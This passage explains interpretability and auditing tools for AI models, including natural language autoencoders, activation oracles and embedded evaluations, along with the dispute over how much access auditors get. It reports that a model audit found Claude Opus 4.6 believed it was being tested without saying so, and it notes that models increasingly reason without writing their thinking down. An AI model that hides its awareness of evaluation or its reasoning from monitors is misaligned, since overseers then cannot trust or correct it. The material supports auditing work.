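*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn a piece of internal activity into a short text, and the other learns to turn the text back into activity. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activity is close to the original, so the text has to preserve information about it. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a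 benchmark similar to the audit games, AI auditors with this method did better than those with other methods, and could succeed without the training data that had been decisive for the human teams.

The training does not directly reward true descriptions. A text can help reconstruct the activity well and still include false details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that such texts contain verifiably false claims about what the model has read, at a rate that does not fall with training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing tests, for example by using activity from several layers. They also found that every test result improved early in training but long training could make some of them worse, so more computing power does not necessarily produce a better tool.

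Another approach trains one model to answer questions about a model's internal activity. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it learns from questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that such models matched or beat the best earlier methods on auditing benchmarks. An auditor could ask one whether the writer of an essay seems to speak a certain dialect, but would again have to think of the question. A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a middle layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they call the work preliminary.

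Anthropic's interpretability team now gives such practical tools priority over its earlier aim of fully explaining how networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only a model's words may miss more problems. The team does not yet consider the tools that translate a model's internal activity into text reliable enough to be a primary defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had already described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

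An unreliable translation can still give a grading audit a useful lead. If the descriptions of low-scoring essays keep mentioning the writer's dialect, the auditor can use 71 pairs to test whether the model deducts points for it. If the lead is false, only those pairs are wasted. But the foundation should not give an applicant the translation as the reason for a grade, because it may mention something that is not in the essay.

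### The dispute over access

Owners object to deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. A leaked model could also be misused. Black-box access carries some of the same risks. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which people used ordinary queries to extract training data, copy a model's abilities and bypass its safeguards.

Some owners also argue that auditors don't need such access. While lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues concern internal activity rather than source code. They support a similar claim for fairness gaps but contradict it for manipulated responses.

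Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. Auditors could run their tests on the owner's computers, perhaps after developing them on a mock model, through an interface that never lets them copy the weights. Keeping the weights secret this way is hard, because someone can reconstruct them from other information, such as certain products of weights and activity. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Finally, contracts and laws could require confidentiality and bar conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Under such rules, an auditor may be less likely to leak secrets than an employee whom a competitor can hire.

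AI companies have begun to try "embedded" evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its claims about safety. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can see much more than outsiders, but they rely on the company's continued cooperation. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who have deep access with a larger number of outside auditors who have less access and more independence.

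They also suggest that the two sides negotiate over more than access. A foundation that will not give access to its grader's internals could offer thousands of free queries, the probabilities behind each mark and the human marks it used for training. For the dialect deduction, these would probably help an auditor more than the network's internal activity. An auditor who suspects that the foundation is substituting other essays' marks should ask for the activity behind each mark or permission to submit essays unannounced, because extra queries through the same channel would not help much. A foundation that rents its grader can agree to unannounced essays, but only the provider can give access to the model's internals.
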